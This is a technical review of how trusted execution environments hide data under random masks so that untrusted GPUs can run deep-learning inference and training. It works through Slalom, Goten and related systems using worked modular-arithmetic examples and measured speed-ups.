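# Trusted execution environments with masked GPU computation for deep learning, and the side-channel problem

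## How a trusted processor can use an untrusted GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a processor where programs work on data that the operating system and the machine's owner should not be able to read. Most TEEs are in ordinary processors (CPUs), which are slow at deep learning. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast at it, but most have no such protection. Since 2018, researchers have built systems that combine the two through masked offloading. The TEE hides the data under random numbers called masks, an unprotected GPU does the heavy arithmetic on the hidden data, and the TEE then removes the effect of the masks. This protects the data only as long as the TEE keeps the masks secret.

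A hospital wants to train an image classifier on patient scans but has too little hardware, so it rents machines from a cloud provider that it does not trust with the scans. The hospital can easily encrypt the scans on disk and on the network. Protecting them during processing is harder, as the Swiss cybersecurity centre (NCSC) explains in *Confidential computing* (2025), because an ordinary program needs its data in readable form in the memory of a machine that the provider controls. In the terms of *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021), the hospital is the data owner and the provider is the platform owner. If the hospital trains or uses a network that belongs to somebody else, that party is the model owner.

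### What a TEE protects

A TEE encrypts its part of the main memory. The processor decrypts data as it reads them, computes on them in isolation from all other software, and encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. An administrator who dumps the TEE's memory gets ciphertext.

A TEE protects the scans only if the provider runs the program the hospital sent, and runs it inside the TEE. Attestation lets the hospital check both. When the rented machine loads the training program into the TEE, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. The processor puts the hash in a report with details such as its model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key that the hardware protects. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hash matches the program it meant to run. It releases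 the key that decrypts the scans only if both checks pass. The report can also include a session key, so that the hospital's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE and not in the provider's software.

Attestation identifies the code by its hash, but it is not evidence that the code is free of bugs. The hash is useful only to someone who has a trusted hash to compare it with.

The older kind of TEE, Intel's SGX, protects a single process or part of one, in what Intel calls an enclave. The operating system stays outside, so there is little code to trust, but developers must either split their program into trusted and untrusted parts or run all of it on a small substitute operating system inside the enclave. The newer kind, the confidential virtual machine, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates the shift to AMD's SEV-SNP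 in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021. Existing software runs in a confidential virtual machine without changes, but the hospital has to trust a complete operating system, and often start-up code from the provider as well. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let the customer verify every stage of the start-up.

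*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a medical review, presents TEEs as a way to process patient data in the cloud without exposing them to the provider's administrators. NCSC is nearly as positive. It notes that trust moves from the provider to the chip manufacturer, and it names timing attacks as the most relevant threat but adds that many of these are still theoretical. ANSSI disagrees in the hospital's case, where the provider is untrusted. It considers TEEs useful as an extra layer of defence but says they cannot withstand targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator, and the chip vendors themselves exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A customer worried about a hostile administrator should choose a provider it trusts or use its own hardware. A hospital with a wholly untrusted provider, the usual setup in this field's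 papers, therefore needs more protection from a TEE than at least one national agency thinks it can give.

### Why a TEE alone is slow

If the hospital accepts the risk and trains entirely inside the TEE, training will be much slower. *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) compared SGX alone with three ordinary GPUs. The GPUs trained VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), about 273 times faster. For two smaller networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the factors were 217 and 80.

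These figures come from GTX 1080 Ti GPUs and a small Intel E-2174G CPU, whose SGX had 128 MB of protected memory. According to Intel, enclaves can use only about 93 to 96 MB of that. VGG16 takes up about 550 MB, so SGX had to keep encrypting pieces of the computation, moving them to ordinary memory and fetching them back. Extra threads made this worse because each needed its own memory. The factor of 273 therefore combines the slowdown from this paging, the slowdown from SGX's other protections, and the difference in speed between one desktop CPU and three GPUs.

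Only the last of these is still large. According to Intel, protected memory was limited to 256 MB before the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server chips and can now reach 512 GB per processor. The old limit existed because SGX used a tree of checksums to guard memory against tampering, and the tree depended on structures on the chip. Intel replaced that with a simpler encryption scheme. It still describes the memory as integrity-protected, but ANSSI writes that the newer SGX no longer provides memory integrity, in exchange for speed and flexibility.

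With the memory limit gone, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the Llama2 language models inside SGX and TDX on recent server CPUs. On a single processor, the overhead compared with the same CPU unprotected was about 5 to 6% for SGX and 6 to 11% for TDX. Across two processors it was larger, up to 230% for SGX, which handles memory attached to a second processor badly. The tests covered inference (running a finished network), not training, but they suggest that the TEE itself is no longer the main obstacle.

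The CPU is the bottleneck. *TENNOR* (2026) explains that CPUs have fewer cores and narrower vector units than GPUs, so a straightforward dense layer runs orders of magnitude slower, and that they stall when the data don't fit in their caches. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) reports that a GPU ran small language models about nine times as fast as a CPU with TDX. I would not rely on that figure, because in the same tests TDX was much faster than an unprotected CPU on the smallest model. No security feature can explain that, so the set-ups evidently differed.

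### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, almost all of which are of two types. Linear layers, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, multiply their input by a table of weights and add up the products. Non-linear layers apply a simpler operation to each number or small group of numbers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and normalisation rescales values to a standard range.

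Masking depends on a property of linear layers: if f is linear, then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Subtracting f(r) from f(x + r) therefore gives f(x), without anyone computing f on x itself. ReLU doesn't have this property. For example, if the input is −3 and the mask is 5, the masked value is 2. ReLU of 2 is 2 and ReLU of 5 is 5, so subtracting gives −3, but the right answer is 0.

Linear layers take most of the computation time. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that non-linear steps took only about 1.5% of the computation when a single CPU thread ran VGG16 on an image. Linear layers take a smaller share in training. In the SGX-only runs of Hashemi and colleagues, they took 84% of the time for VGG16 but only 61% for ResNet50, which has many normalisation steps. If a GPU did all the linear work instantly and nothing else changed, VGG16 would train about six times faster and ResNet50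 about two and a half times faster. The actual limit is somewhat higher, because the remaining steps also speed up when the enclave has less to hold in memory. Still, masked offloading can close only part of the 273-fold gap.

### From decimals to a finite field

Neural networks compute with decimal numbers, which are hard to mask well. If the TEE adds a random number between 0 and 100 to a secret between 0 and 100, a sum of 190 reveals that the secret is at least 90. Arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, avoids this problem. The integers from 0 to p − 1 form a finite field when every result is reduced to its remainder after division by a prime p. In this field, a masked value can be any of these integers, whatever the secret is.

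The network's numbers therefore have to become integers first, a step called quantisation. Tramèr and Boneh multiply every input and weight by 2⁸, or 256, and round to the nearest integer. They use the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. An input of 0.5 becomes 128. A weight of −0.25 becomes −64, which in the field is 16,777,213 − 64 = 16,777,149. After the multiplication, the TEE reads any result above p/2 as a negative number and divides by 256 twice, because both factors were scaled by 256. In this example, the TEE reads the result as 128 × −64 = −8,192 and divides it by 65,536 to get −0.125, which equals 0.5 × −0.25.

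Rounding reduces precision slightly, so VGG16's classification accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.6%, and ResNet50's from 76.9% to 76.4%. A result can also grow too large for the field and wrap around to a wrong value. With these settings, a layer's outputs have to stay between roughly −128 and 128 in the original decimals. Hashemi and colleagues, who use a slightly larger prime, had to rescale VGG16's values during training to keep them in range, while the normalisation layers in their other two networks already did this.

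### Why the mask hides everything

Suppose the TEE draws a mask r uniformly at random from the p elements of the field and sends the GPU y = x + r. For any input x, exactly one mask, y − x, produces a given y, and the TEE draws that mask with probability 1/p. Every masked value is therefore equally likely whatever the input, so seeing y reveals nothing about x. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.

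In a small example modulo 101, a layer has two weights, (3, 5), and the secret input is (4, 7). The true answer is 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47.

1. The TEE draws the mask (77, 50) and adds it to the input. The GPU receives (81, 57).
2. The GPU computes 3 × 81 + 5 × 57 = 528. Since 528 = 5 × 101 + 23, it returns 23.
3. The TEE needs the mask's own product: 3 × 77 + 5 × 50 = 481, which is 77 modulo 101. (That it equals the first mask value is a coincidence.)
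4. The TEE subtracts: 23 − 77 = −54, and −54 + 101 = 47.

The GPU's operator has the number 81 but cannot determine the first input from it. The input could be 4 with a mask of 77, 0 with a mask of 81, or 90 with a mask of 92, since 90 + 92 = 182 and 182 − 101 = 81. All 101 possible inputs fit equally well, so a faster computer would not help.

The guarantee holds only if the TEE uses each mask once, because subtracting two values that carry the same mask cancels it and leaves the difference between the two inputs. Real systems also tend to generate masks from a short secret seed with a cryptographic generator, as Tramèr and Boneh do, so the guarantee is not strictly perfect and depends on no one breaking the generator. Masking also slows computation. *SpliTEE* (2026) applies the same kind of mask to parts of a language model, with 8-bit quantisation and a prime of 10,485,767, and finds it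 slower than the paper's own method, which adds noise that limits leakage without ruling it out.

The mask's product in step 3 takes exactly as much multiplication as the product the TEE is meant to avoid computing, so the TEE would save nothing by computing the mask's product on the spot. Slalom therefore computes the mask products in advance.

### Who does what

| Work | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|
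| Multiplying masked inputs by weights | GPU | Most of the arithmetic, and masks pass through it |
| Decrypting the data and quantising them | TEE | Involves readable data |
| Drawing, adding and removing masks | TEE | Anyone who has a mask can undo it |
| ReLU, max pooling, normalisation | TEE | Masks do not pass through them |
| Checking the GPU's results, in systems that do so | TEE | The GPU's operator could falsify them |

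Because linear and nonlinear layers alternate, data cross between the TEE and the GPU at every linear layer. Tramèr and Boneh report that processing one image with VGG16 transfers more than 50 MB, so the GPU has to be in or near the same machine. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a similar split for language models on a user's own device, with the heavy linear algebra on the GPU and the light or sensitive steps in the TEE.

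Every step in the TEE's rows handles secrets, which can leak through side channels. A side channel reveals information through how a computation runs rather than through its output. Examples include the time a step takes and the access pattern, which is the sequence of memory addresses a program touches. The access pattern can be visible even when the memory's contents are encrypted. In the example above, an attacker who learned the mask value 77 this way and also held the GPU's 81 could subtract to get the patient's 4. Tramèr and Boneh considered such leaks a minor concern because a standard network performs the same operations whatever its input, and Hashemi and colleagues placed them outside the scope of their work. Later experiments have directly tested Tramèr and Boneh's assumption.

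### Inputs, weights and correct results

"Secure" can mean three different things here, and a system may offer one without the others.

The mask in the example protects the input but not the weights, which the GPU received in the clear as (3, 5). The hospital may not mind if it trains a well-known architecture and cares only about the scans, though weights trained on patient data can reveal information about the patients. A company that has spent a lot of money on a model will care much more about hiding its weights. In the on-device setting, the model's owner wants to hide the weights from the person who owns the GPU and supplies the input. Neither Slalom nor DarKnight hides weights from the GPU. Hiding both the weights and the input is harder. If the TEE also adds a mask s to the weights, the GPU computes (w + s)(x + r) = wx + wr + sx + sr, and the TEE has to remove three unwanted terms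 instead of one.

The third property is correctness. If the GPU returns 24 instead of 23, the TEE subtracts 77 as before and gets 48. The masking does not reveal the error, and a provider that wanted to save money or sabotage the classifier could exploit that. The TEE needs a separate check that takes less computation than redoing the multiplication. Some systems are designed to provide only this property. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) aims to prove to an auditor that training added the required noise, so the TEE draws the noise itself and checks the GPU's work by recomputing parts of it. *SpliTEE* omits the check because it assumes that the GPU's operator may look at the data but will not tamper with the results, an assumption the hospital has no particular reason to make about its provider.

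## Slalom: private inference with masks computed in advance

In Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, ICLR 2019), the TEE computes the mask products in advance, while the machine is idle. When an input arrives, the TEE mostly has to add and subtract.

Slalom covers inference only. It suits cases where the provider already has the network, either as its owner or because the network is public, and the client wants to keep the input private. The hospital might send scans to a diagnostic network that the provider has trained. The GPU has access to the weights, but the provider already has them.

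### The protocol, layer by layer

In the offline phase, before any scan arrives, the TEE draws a mask rᵢ for each linear layer i, with one random field element for each of the layer's inputs, and computes uᵢ = rᵢWᵢ, where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix. It can regenerate the masks from a short seed, but it has to store the products in full. It encrypts them and puts them in the machine's ordinary memory or on disk.

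In the online phase, a scan passes through each layer as follows:

1. The TEE regenerates rᵢ and sends the GPU xᵢ + rᵢ, where xᵢ is the layer's input.
2. The GPU multiplies this by the weights and returns (xᵢ + rᵢ)Wᵢ.
3. The TEE fetches and decrypts uᵢ and subtracts it, which leaves xᵢWᵢ.
4. The TEE checks that the result is correct and stops if it is not.
5. The TEE rescales the result and applies the non-linear step, such as ReLU. This gives the input to the next layer.

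In the earlier example modulo 101, the weights were (3, 5), the mask was (77, 50) and their product was 77. With Slalom, the TEE would have computed that product the night before. When the scan came, the TEE would need two additions to mask the input and one subtraction to unmask the answer.

The TEE uses each mask and its product once, so every image needs its own set. VGG16's linear layers have 13.6 million outputs in total, so at four bytes each, the stored products take about 54 MB per image.

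### Checking the GPU's answers

For step 4, Slalom uses an algorithm that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check a matrix C that the GPU returns as the product of two n × n matrices A and B, the TEE draws a vector s of n random numbers, computes Bs and then A(Bs), and compares the result with Cs. If C is correct, the two always agree. The check takes three matrix-vector products of n² multiplications each, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. For n = 2,048, the check takes 12.6 million multiplications and the full product takes 8.6 billion.

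A wrong C passes the check with a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of values from which the TEE draws each entry of s. If C is wrong, C − AB has a row with at least one non-zero entry, and the check passes only if that row multiplied by s gives zero. For any choice of the other entries of s, only one value of the entry that multiplies the non-zero entry makes the sum zero, because the arithmetic is in a field. Repeating the check k times with fresh random vectors lowers the bound to 1/mᵏ.

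The weights are fixed during inference, so the check takes even less computation. For a layer y = xW, the TEE computes Ws once in advance. It then only has to compare y·s with x·(Ws), which takes one multiplication per element of x and one per element of y.

Suppose the example layer has a second output, with weights (2, 1). The input (4, 7) then gives 47 and 15. Let the secret vector s be (10, 4). In advance, the TEE computes 3 × 10 + 2 × 4 = 38 and 5 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 54. To check the GPU's answer, it confirms that 47 × 10 + 15 × 4 and 4 × 38 + 7 × 54 are equal, and both are 530. If the GPU had returned 48 for the first output, the first sum would be 540, and the TEE would detect the error. An error of 1 in the first output and 48 in the second would pass, because 10 × 1 + 4 × 48 = 202 = 2 × 101, which is 0 modulo 101. The GPU's operator could choose such an error only by knowing s or by luck.

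The check saves nothing in such a small layer, but VGG16 has a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which takes 16.8 million multiplications to compute and 8,192 to check once. Because s stays hidden from the GPU, the TEE can use the same s for every layer and every image, and the chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. The TEE also no longer has to hold the weights, which reduces what it keeps in memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB, within SGX's old memory limit.

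Tramèr and Boneh draw the entries of s from about a million values (−2¹⁹ to 2¹⁹) and run the check twice per layer. An incorrect layer result then passes with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, so a cheating provider has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result accepted in a 50-layer network. A single check with a much larger set of values would give the same bound, but the products would be too large for double-precision numbers to represent exactly.

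The measured speedup is smaller than expected from the number of multiplications. For square matrices up to 2,048 × 2,048, checking a product inside the enclave was only 4 to 8 times faster than computing it. Outside the enclave, on the same processor, checking was 10 to 100 times faster for large matrices, so SGX's slow memory probably accounts for part of the difference.

### Measured speed

Tramèr and Boneh ran the enclave on one thread of an Intel Core i7-6700, a Skylake desktop processor, and the outsourced layers on an Nvidia Titan XP GPU in the same machine. The networks classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the number of images processed per second, relative to running the whole network in the enclave.

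| Network | Correctness check only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 13.0× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4× | 5.0× | 4.1× |
| ResNets, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4× | not reported | 4.4–9.0× |

MobileNet is a network for phones, designed to use as few multiplications per layer as possible, so the GPU has little work to take over. The fused version drops a non-linear step in the middle of each block, so the TEE can send the whole block to the GPU at once. The standard version ran only 3.6 times faster when Slalom only checked correctness.

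The ResNet figures with masking come from a preliminary implementation. It performed all the operations, so the timings are meaningful, but it did not use properly constructed mask products.

Most of the speed-up does not depend on SGX's old memory limit, although SGX handled the 550 MB VGG16 network badly. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the tests on the same processor without SGX, the gain with masking was still 8.1 times for VGG16 and 3.9 times for MobileNet.

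An unprotected GPU processed over 50 times as many images per second as the enclave. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) puts the GPU's lead over Slalom at about 10 times. A better GPU would hardly narrow this gap, because the GPU's work took up at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the TEE spent the rest masking, unmasking and checking.

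On newer hardware and language models, the gain is smaller. *SpliTEE* reports that Llama-3.2-3B ran about 14 times slower in an Intel TDX virtual machine than on the GPU. Sending the linear layers to the GPU without masking only doubled the speed, partly because the TEE keeps more of the work. A language model's attention step multiplies two tables that both depend on the prompt, so there is no fixed weight table with which to prepare a mask product. A version of Slalom adapted to the model took almost 5 seconds longer than the paper's noise-based method to generate 800 tokens (word fragments).

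Quantisation also changed the text. None of the 100 answers from the adapted Slalom matched the original model's, and only 20% of the tokens agreed. Token agreement overstates the change, because one different token early in an answer shifts everything after it. The answers scored 93% on a measure of similarity in meaning. Still, rounding that barely affects an image classifier visibly changes a language model's output.

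### The cost of the offline phase

Slalom's speed-ups count only the online phase. In the offline phase, the TEE multiplies a mask as large as the real input by the same weights, once for every future image. Ng, Chow and colleagues, in *Goten* (2021), object that this is not "truly" outsourcing, since the TEE takes as long to process the mask as it would to process the input itself. Once the TEE has used up the stored products, it cannot outsource any more work.

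Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024) that the offline and online phases together take longer than running the network in the TEE without a GPU. For VGG16, the offline phase takes about as long as the plain enclave run and the online phase adds about a tenth, so the total is roughly 9% longer.

Tramèr and Boneh present the two-phase design as suited to data that arrive at irregular intervals but need fast processing. A radiology department that sends all its scans in the morning would be one example. A provider whose machines are busy around the clock gains nothing, because it has no idle time in which to prepare masks. Storage also limits how many masks can be prepared in advance. Their enclave ran MobileNet at 16 images per second, so in an eight-hour night it could prepare masks for about 460,000 images. MobileNet's linear layers have 5 million outputs,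 or 20 MB per image, so the stored products would fill about 9 TB.

The code that Tramèr and Boneh released does not run the offline phase securely either. Bruhns and colleagues found that it computes the mask products outside the enclave, with a comment describing this as "obviously insecure" and done for simplicity. The online timings are still valid, but the code would need a secure offline phase before anyone could use it on private data.

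Bruhns and colleagues also propose having the GPU do most of the offline work. The GPU generates a public list of several hundred random vectors and multiplies each by the weights. The TEE adds up a secret random subset of the vectors to get a fresh mask. Because the layer is linear, adding up the matching products gives the mask's product with the weights, so the TEE does additions instead of matrix multiplications. The GPU's operator knows the whole list but not the subset. Recovering the subset from the sum is the subset sum problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. With 453 vectors, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

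They estimate that this speeds up the preparation by 2.2 to 11 times. They based the estimate on timings of matrix multiplications, not of a complete network. The multiplications ran 1,000 to 5,000 times faster on an Nvidia H100 GPU than in SGX on two recent server processors. The mask's secrecy now depends on the hardness of subset sum as well as on the random number generator.

### What the security proof assumes

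Tramèr and Boneh prove that Slalom guarantees privacy and correctness between the TEE and the GPU. Privacy means that the GPU's operator cannot tell from everything it receives which of any two inputs the TEE is processing. The proof first replaces the generated masks with truly random ones. Every message to the GPU is then encrypted with a one-time pad, so the messages have the same distribution whatever the input. Anyone who could tell two inputs apart in the real protocol could therefore also tell the generator's output from true randomness, which a secure generator rules out. For correctness, the probability that the TEE accepts a wrong final answer is at most about n/mᵏ for n linear layers, which gives the 1 in 22 billion figure.

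The hospital is a remote client, and a corollary extends the guarantee to remote clients if the TEE is secure, meaning that it "acts as a trusted third party" on the provider's machine. Tramèr and Boneh do not model SGX formally, and the proof covers only the messages that cross between the TEE and the GPU. If the provider learns a mask by watching the enclave at work, the theorem doesn't apply. The correctness guarantee similarly depends on keeping s secret, because someone who knows s can construct errors that always pass, as the example with s = (10, 4) showed.

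### Why the method fails for training

Training runs each batch of examples forward through the network, then backward to find how each weight should change (the gradients), and updates the weights before the next batch. The backward pass is also mostly linear operations, so masking could in principle cover it. Tramèr and Boneh leave training as an open problem, mainly because the stored products become useless once the weights change.

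Suppose an update changes the example's weights from (3, 5) to (4, 5). The GPU receives the same masked input, (81, 57), and returns 4 × 81 + 5 × 57 = 609, which is 3 modulo 101. Subtracting the stored product, 77, gives 27 instead of the correct 4 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 51. To get 51, the TEE would have to subtract the mask's product with the new weights, which is 53. It could correct the old product by multiplying the mask by the change in the weights, but an update usually changes all of them, so the correction takes as much work as a new product. The TEE also cannot compute the new products in advance, because it does not know the next weights until it has finished the current batch. The offline phase would have to take place during training, where Ng and colleagues' objection applies in full.

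Quantisation is also harder in training. Slalom multiplies every number by 256 and rounds, so a gradient of 0.001 becomes 0.256, which rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged. A larger scale would preserve small gradients but make large values overflow the field. Weight magnitudes also change substantially during training, so a scale that works at the start may not work later.

The correctness check is easier to adapt to training. The precomputed Ws becomes invalid when the weights change, but the TEE can run the basic form of Freivalds' check on a large batch at once, which spreads the computation over many examples. *GOAT* (2020) describes a system that does this for training and reduces the work further by checking only a random selection of batches. It also sets a low limit on gradient size, which restricts the damage an unchecked batch can do. Training was 2 to 20 times faster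 than in a TEE alone, but the system provides integrity but not privacy.

Finally, Slalom exposes the weights to the GPU, which a hospital training its own network may not accept. Ng and colleagues argue that private training has to protect the weights as well as the data.

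## Goten: training with hidden weights on three servers

Goten, which Ng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, trains a network on GPUs without revealing the data or the weights to them. Slalom's stored products become useless once the weights change. Goten instead prepares products of only random numbers, which work with any weights. This requires a second enclave, two more GPUs and an assumption about who controls the machines.

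Hiding the weights also helps protect the data. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists attacks that reconstruct training examples from a model or its gradients, and others that determine whether a particular record was in the training set. A provider that can read the weights after every batch can estimate the gradients from the changes. DarKnight (Hashemi and colleagues) does not prevent this because it leaves the weights visible to the GPUs.

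### Multiplying two secrets

Goten runs on three servers, A, B and C. A and B each have an SGX enclave and a GPU, and C needs only a GPU. The hospital attests both enclaves and sends its scans to one, which forwards them to the other. Both enclaves then run the same training program from the same random seeds, so they pick the same batches, hold the same weights and compute the same non-linear layers.

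At a linear layer, both enclaves know the weights W and the input x and need the product Wx. Suppose they mask both with random numbers u and v, giving e = W − u and f = x − v. A GPU can safely compute ef from these, but working out the unwanted terms Wv and ux would take the enclaves as long as working out Wx. In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver published a way round this, which rests on the following identity:

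Wx = Wf + ex − ef + uv

The term ef contains only masked values, and uv contains only random numbers. The other two terms each multiply a masked value by a secret, so no single GPU may compute them. The enclaves therefore split each secret into two shares, each random on its own. For W, they draw a random W_A and set W_B = W − W_A, so W_A f and W_B f add up to Wf. They split x in the same way.

For one layer, the protocol runs as follows:

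1. GPU C generates u and v from seeds that it shares with the enclaves, computes z = uv and sends z to both enclaves.
2. Each enclave regenerates u and v from the same seeds and computes e and f.
3. Enclave A sends its own GPU the values W_A, x_A, e and f. Enclave B sends its GPU W_B, x_B, e and f.
4. GPU A computes y_A = W_A f + e x_A. GPU B computes y_B = W_B f + e x_B − ef. Each sends its result to both enclaves.
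5. Each enclave adds z + y_A + y_B.

To see that the sum is right, add the two partial results first. The shares combine, so y_A + y_B = Wf + ex − ef. Replacing e and f by their definitions gives

W(x − v) + (W − u)x − (W − u)(x − v) = Wx − uv,

and adding z = uv leaves Wx. The derivation uses only the fact that the operation is linear in each of its two inputs, so it holds for convolutions as well as matrix products.

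For example, working modulo 101, the enclaves split a weight of 3 into 60 and 44, and an input of 4 into 33 and 72. The masks u = 20 and v = 90 give e = 84 and f = 15.

| GPU | What it holds | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| C | u = 20, v = 90 | 20 × 90 = 1,800, which is 83 |
| A | shares 60 and 33, e = 84, f = 15 | 60 × 15 + 84 × 33 = 3,672, which is 36 |
| B | shares 44 and 72, e = 84, f = 15 | 44 × 15 + 84 × 72 − 84 × 15 = 5,448, which is 95 |

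The enclaves add 83 + 36 + 95 = 214, which is 12 modulo 101, the correct product of 3 and 4. GPU A's four numbers are equally consistent with every possible weight and input, and so are GPU B's. GPU C never receives anything that depends on the secrets. The three results must be encrypted on their way to the enclaves, because anyone who held all three could add them to get the product.

Ng and colleagues point out that the backward pass consists of products of the same kind. A layer's weight gradient is its output gradient times its input, and the gradient passed back is its output gradient times its weights. The enclaves therefore run the same protocol for both. Each product needs fresh random numbers, but GPU C can prepare them without knowing the weights.

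The protocol has no counterpart to Slalom's correctness check, so if a GPU returned a false result, the enclaves would train on it. Ng and colleagues assume that the servers follow the protocol, on the grounds that TEEs can guarantee the integrity of the code, but that guarantee covers only the enclaves, not the GPUs. The enclaves could run Freivalds' check themselves, since they know both W and x, though this would take some extra time.

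### One message out and one back

In Beaver's original protocol, each party holds only its shares of the two secrets, so neither can compute e or f alone. They must exchange masked shares before they can multiply. In Goten, each enclave has W, x and the seeds, so both compute the same e and f without communicating. Each enclave then sends its GPU one message and gets one back with the result. The message from server C doesn't depend on anything the other servers compute, so it can arrive in advance.

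Ng and colleagues estimate that this cuts traffic by roughly 75% compared with the original protocol, and it saves servers A and B one of three rounds. The saving matters more than it would in Slalom, where the TEE and the GPU are in the same machine, because every linear layer in Goten has to wait for results to cross a network in both the forward and backward passes. The saving requires each enclave to compute every non-linear layer in full, which duplicates work.

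### Quantisation that follows the numbers

The GPU libraries that Goten uses have no integer arithmetic modulo a prime, so Goten, like Slalom, stores field elements as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which represent integers exactly up to 2⁵³. Slalom's GPU multiplies a large masked input by a small weight, but in Goten both factors can be as large as the prime q. Each output is a sum of k such products, so Goten needs q²k < 2⁵³. The true result must also fit in the field, which requires p²k < q if the quantised numbers are at most p in size. Combining the two conditions gives p⁴k³ < 2⁵³.

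This allows about 13 bits per number for a single product, but a layer can add up thousands of products. With 8-bit numbers, which have magnitudes up to 128, the inequality holds for sums of up to about 320 terms. A longer sum has to be computed in pieces, or it satisfies the inequality only if enough positive and negative terms cancel.

Goten replaces Slalom's fixed scale with a method from *SWALP* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which trains networks with 8-bit numbers. For each batch, the enclave finds the largest absolute value in a table of numbers and rounds its base-2 logarithm down to get an exponent E. It then multiplies every entry by 2 to the power 6 − E, which puts the largest absolute value between 64 and 128, and rounds the entries to whole numbers. The inputs and the weights each get their own exponent, and the enclave uses both to scale the result back.

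Goten's scaling preserves a gradient of 0.001, which would round to zero at Slalom's scale. If this gradient is the largest value in its table, E is −10 and the scale is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so the gradient becomes 65.536. Goten rounds this up to 66 about 54% of the time and down to 65 otherwise. The rounding is therefore correct on average, and small values still have an effect over many batches. Finding the maximum and rescaling take three passes over the data, some of which the enclave can merge with the masking.

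Goten applies this only to numbers sent to the GPUs. The enclaves use floating-point numbers for the non-linear layers and weight updates. Yang and colleagues went further, storing the weights in 8 bits and keeping a more precise running average of them.

Ng and colleagues cite the SWALP experiments by Yang and colleagues as evidence that quantisation reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point on VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. The published results are for the larger VGG-16, and they support a small loss on easy images. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, the test error was 7.36% with one exponent per table and 6.81% with ordinary training. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, the 8-bit version of ResNet-18 had an error of 34.89%, compared with 29.74% for the full-precision version. Goten's evaluation did not include ImageNet,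 so its quantisation may reduce accuracy much more on harder tasks.

### Avoiding SGX's paging

VGG-11 does not fit in the roughly 90 MB available to Ng and colleagues' enclaves. Each time the operating system swaps a piece of an enclave's memory, the processor has to leave enclave mode and return. They cite measurements in which memory access became 10 to 1,000 times slower.

Goten's enclave does the swapping itself, without leaving enclave mode. It encrypts a block of its own memory, writes the block to ordinary memory, and reads it back and decrypts it when needed. It also merges steps that use the same data, and processes the non-linear layers a few images at a time so that less data has to move.

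### Measured speed

The evaluation compared Goten with CaffeScone, a baseline Ng and colleagues built by running the deep-learning framework Caffe entirely inside an SGX enclave. Both systems trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Each used the batch size that suited its memory, so the times per batch are not directly comparable. The last column gives the speed-up per image.

| | CaffeScone, 128 images | Goten, 512 images | Speed-up per image |
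|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | 9,243 ms | 5,990 ms | 6.17× |
| Non-linear layers | 6,774 ms | 3,378 ms | 8.02× |
| Whole batch | 16,017 ms | 9,368 ms | 6.84× |

Goten took 18.3 milliseconds per image and CaffeScone took 125. Goten was 132 times as fast as Falcon, a purely cryptographic system, though Falcon trained a larger network.

Goten sped up the non-linear layers more than the linear ones, even though both systems compute the non-linear layers in an enclave. Ng and colleagues attribute this mostly to memory handling. If CaffeScone had processed its non-linear layers as fast as Goten did, it would have taken about 79 milliseconds per image, and Goten would have been only 4.3 times as fast. Newer SGX processors have far more protected memory, which should remove much of Goten's advantage in the non-linear layers. Goten also used three servers with one Nvidia V100 GPU each, while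 CaffeScone ran on a single desktop processor. Three copies of CaffeScone that shared the work perfectly would process 86,400 images an hour, a little under half of Goten's figure.

Throughput alone does not determine training time, because a quantised network may need more passes over the data. Goten reached 85% test accuracy 10.8 times faster than CaffeScone, but 89% only 4.9 times faster. CaffeScone later reached 90%, which Goten did not reach within 200 passes. Goten took less than 40 hours to reach 89% according to the paper, and 34 hours according to the slides.

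Quantisation is probably only part of the reason for the 90% ceiling, since Yang and colleagues' 8-bit VGG-16 reached about 93% on the same images. Goten also used batches four times as large as CaffeScone's with the same learning rate, which alone can change how a network converges.

The second task is close to the hospital's. Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11 on images of breast tissue to detect invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer. Goten reached 82% accuracy in 94 seconds and 86% in 46.8 minutes. Its speed-up over CaffeScone varied from 3.4 to 13.7 times depending on the accuracy level, with no clear trend. For 86%, the paper's table gives a speed-up of 7.28 times, but its text gives 6.4. At the CIFAR-10 rate, 94 seconds is enough for only about ten batches, so the early figures depend heavily on when a jagged accuracy curve crosses a threshold. The result still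 shows that 8-bit training can work on medical images. An earlier study with AlexNet, a smaller network, had reached 84%.

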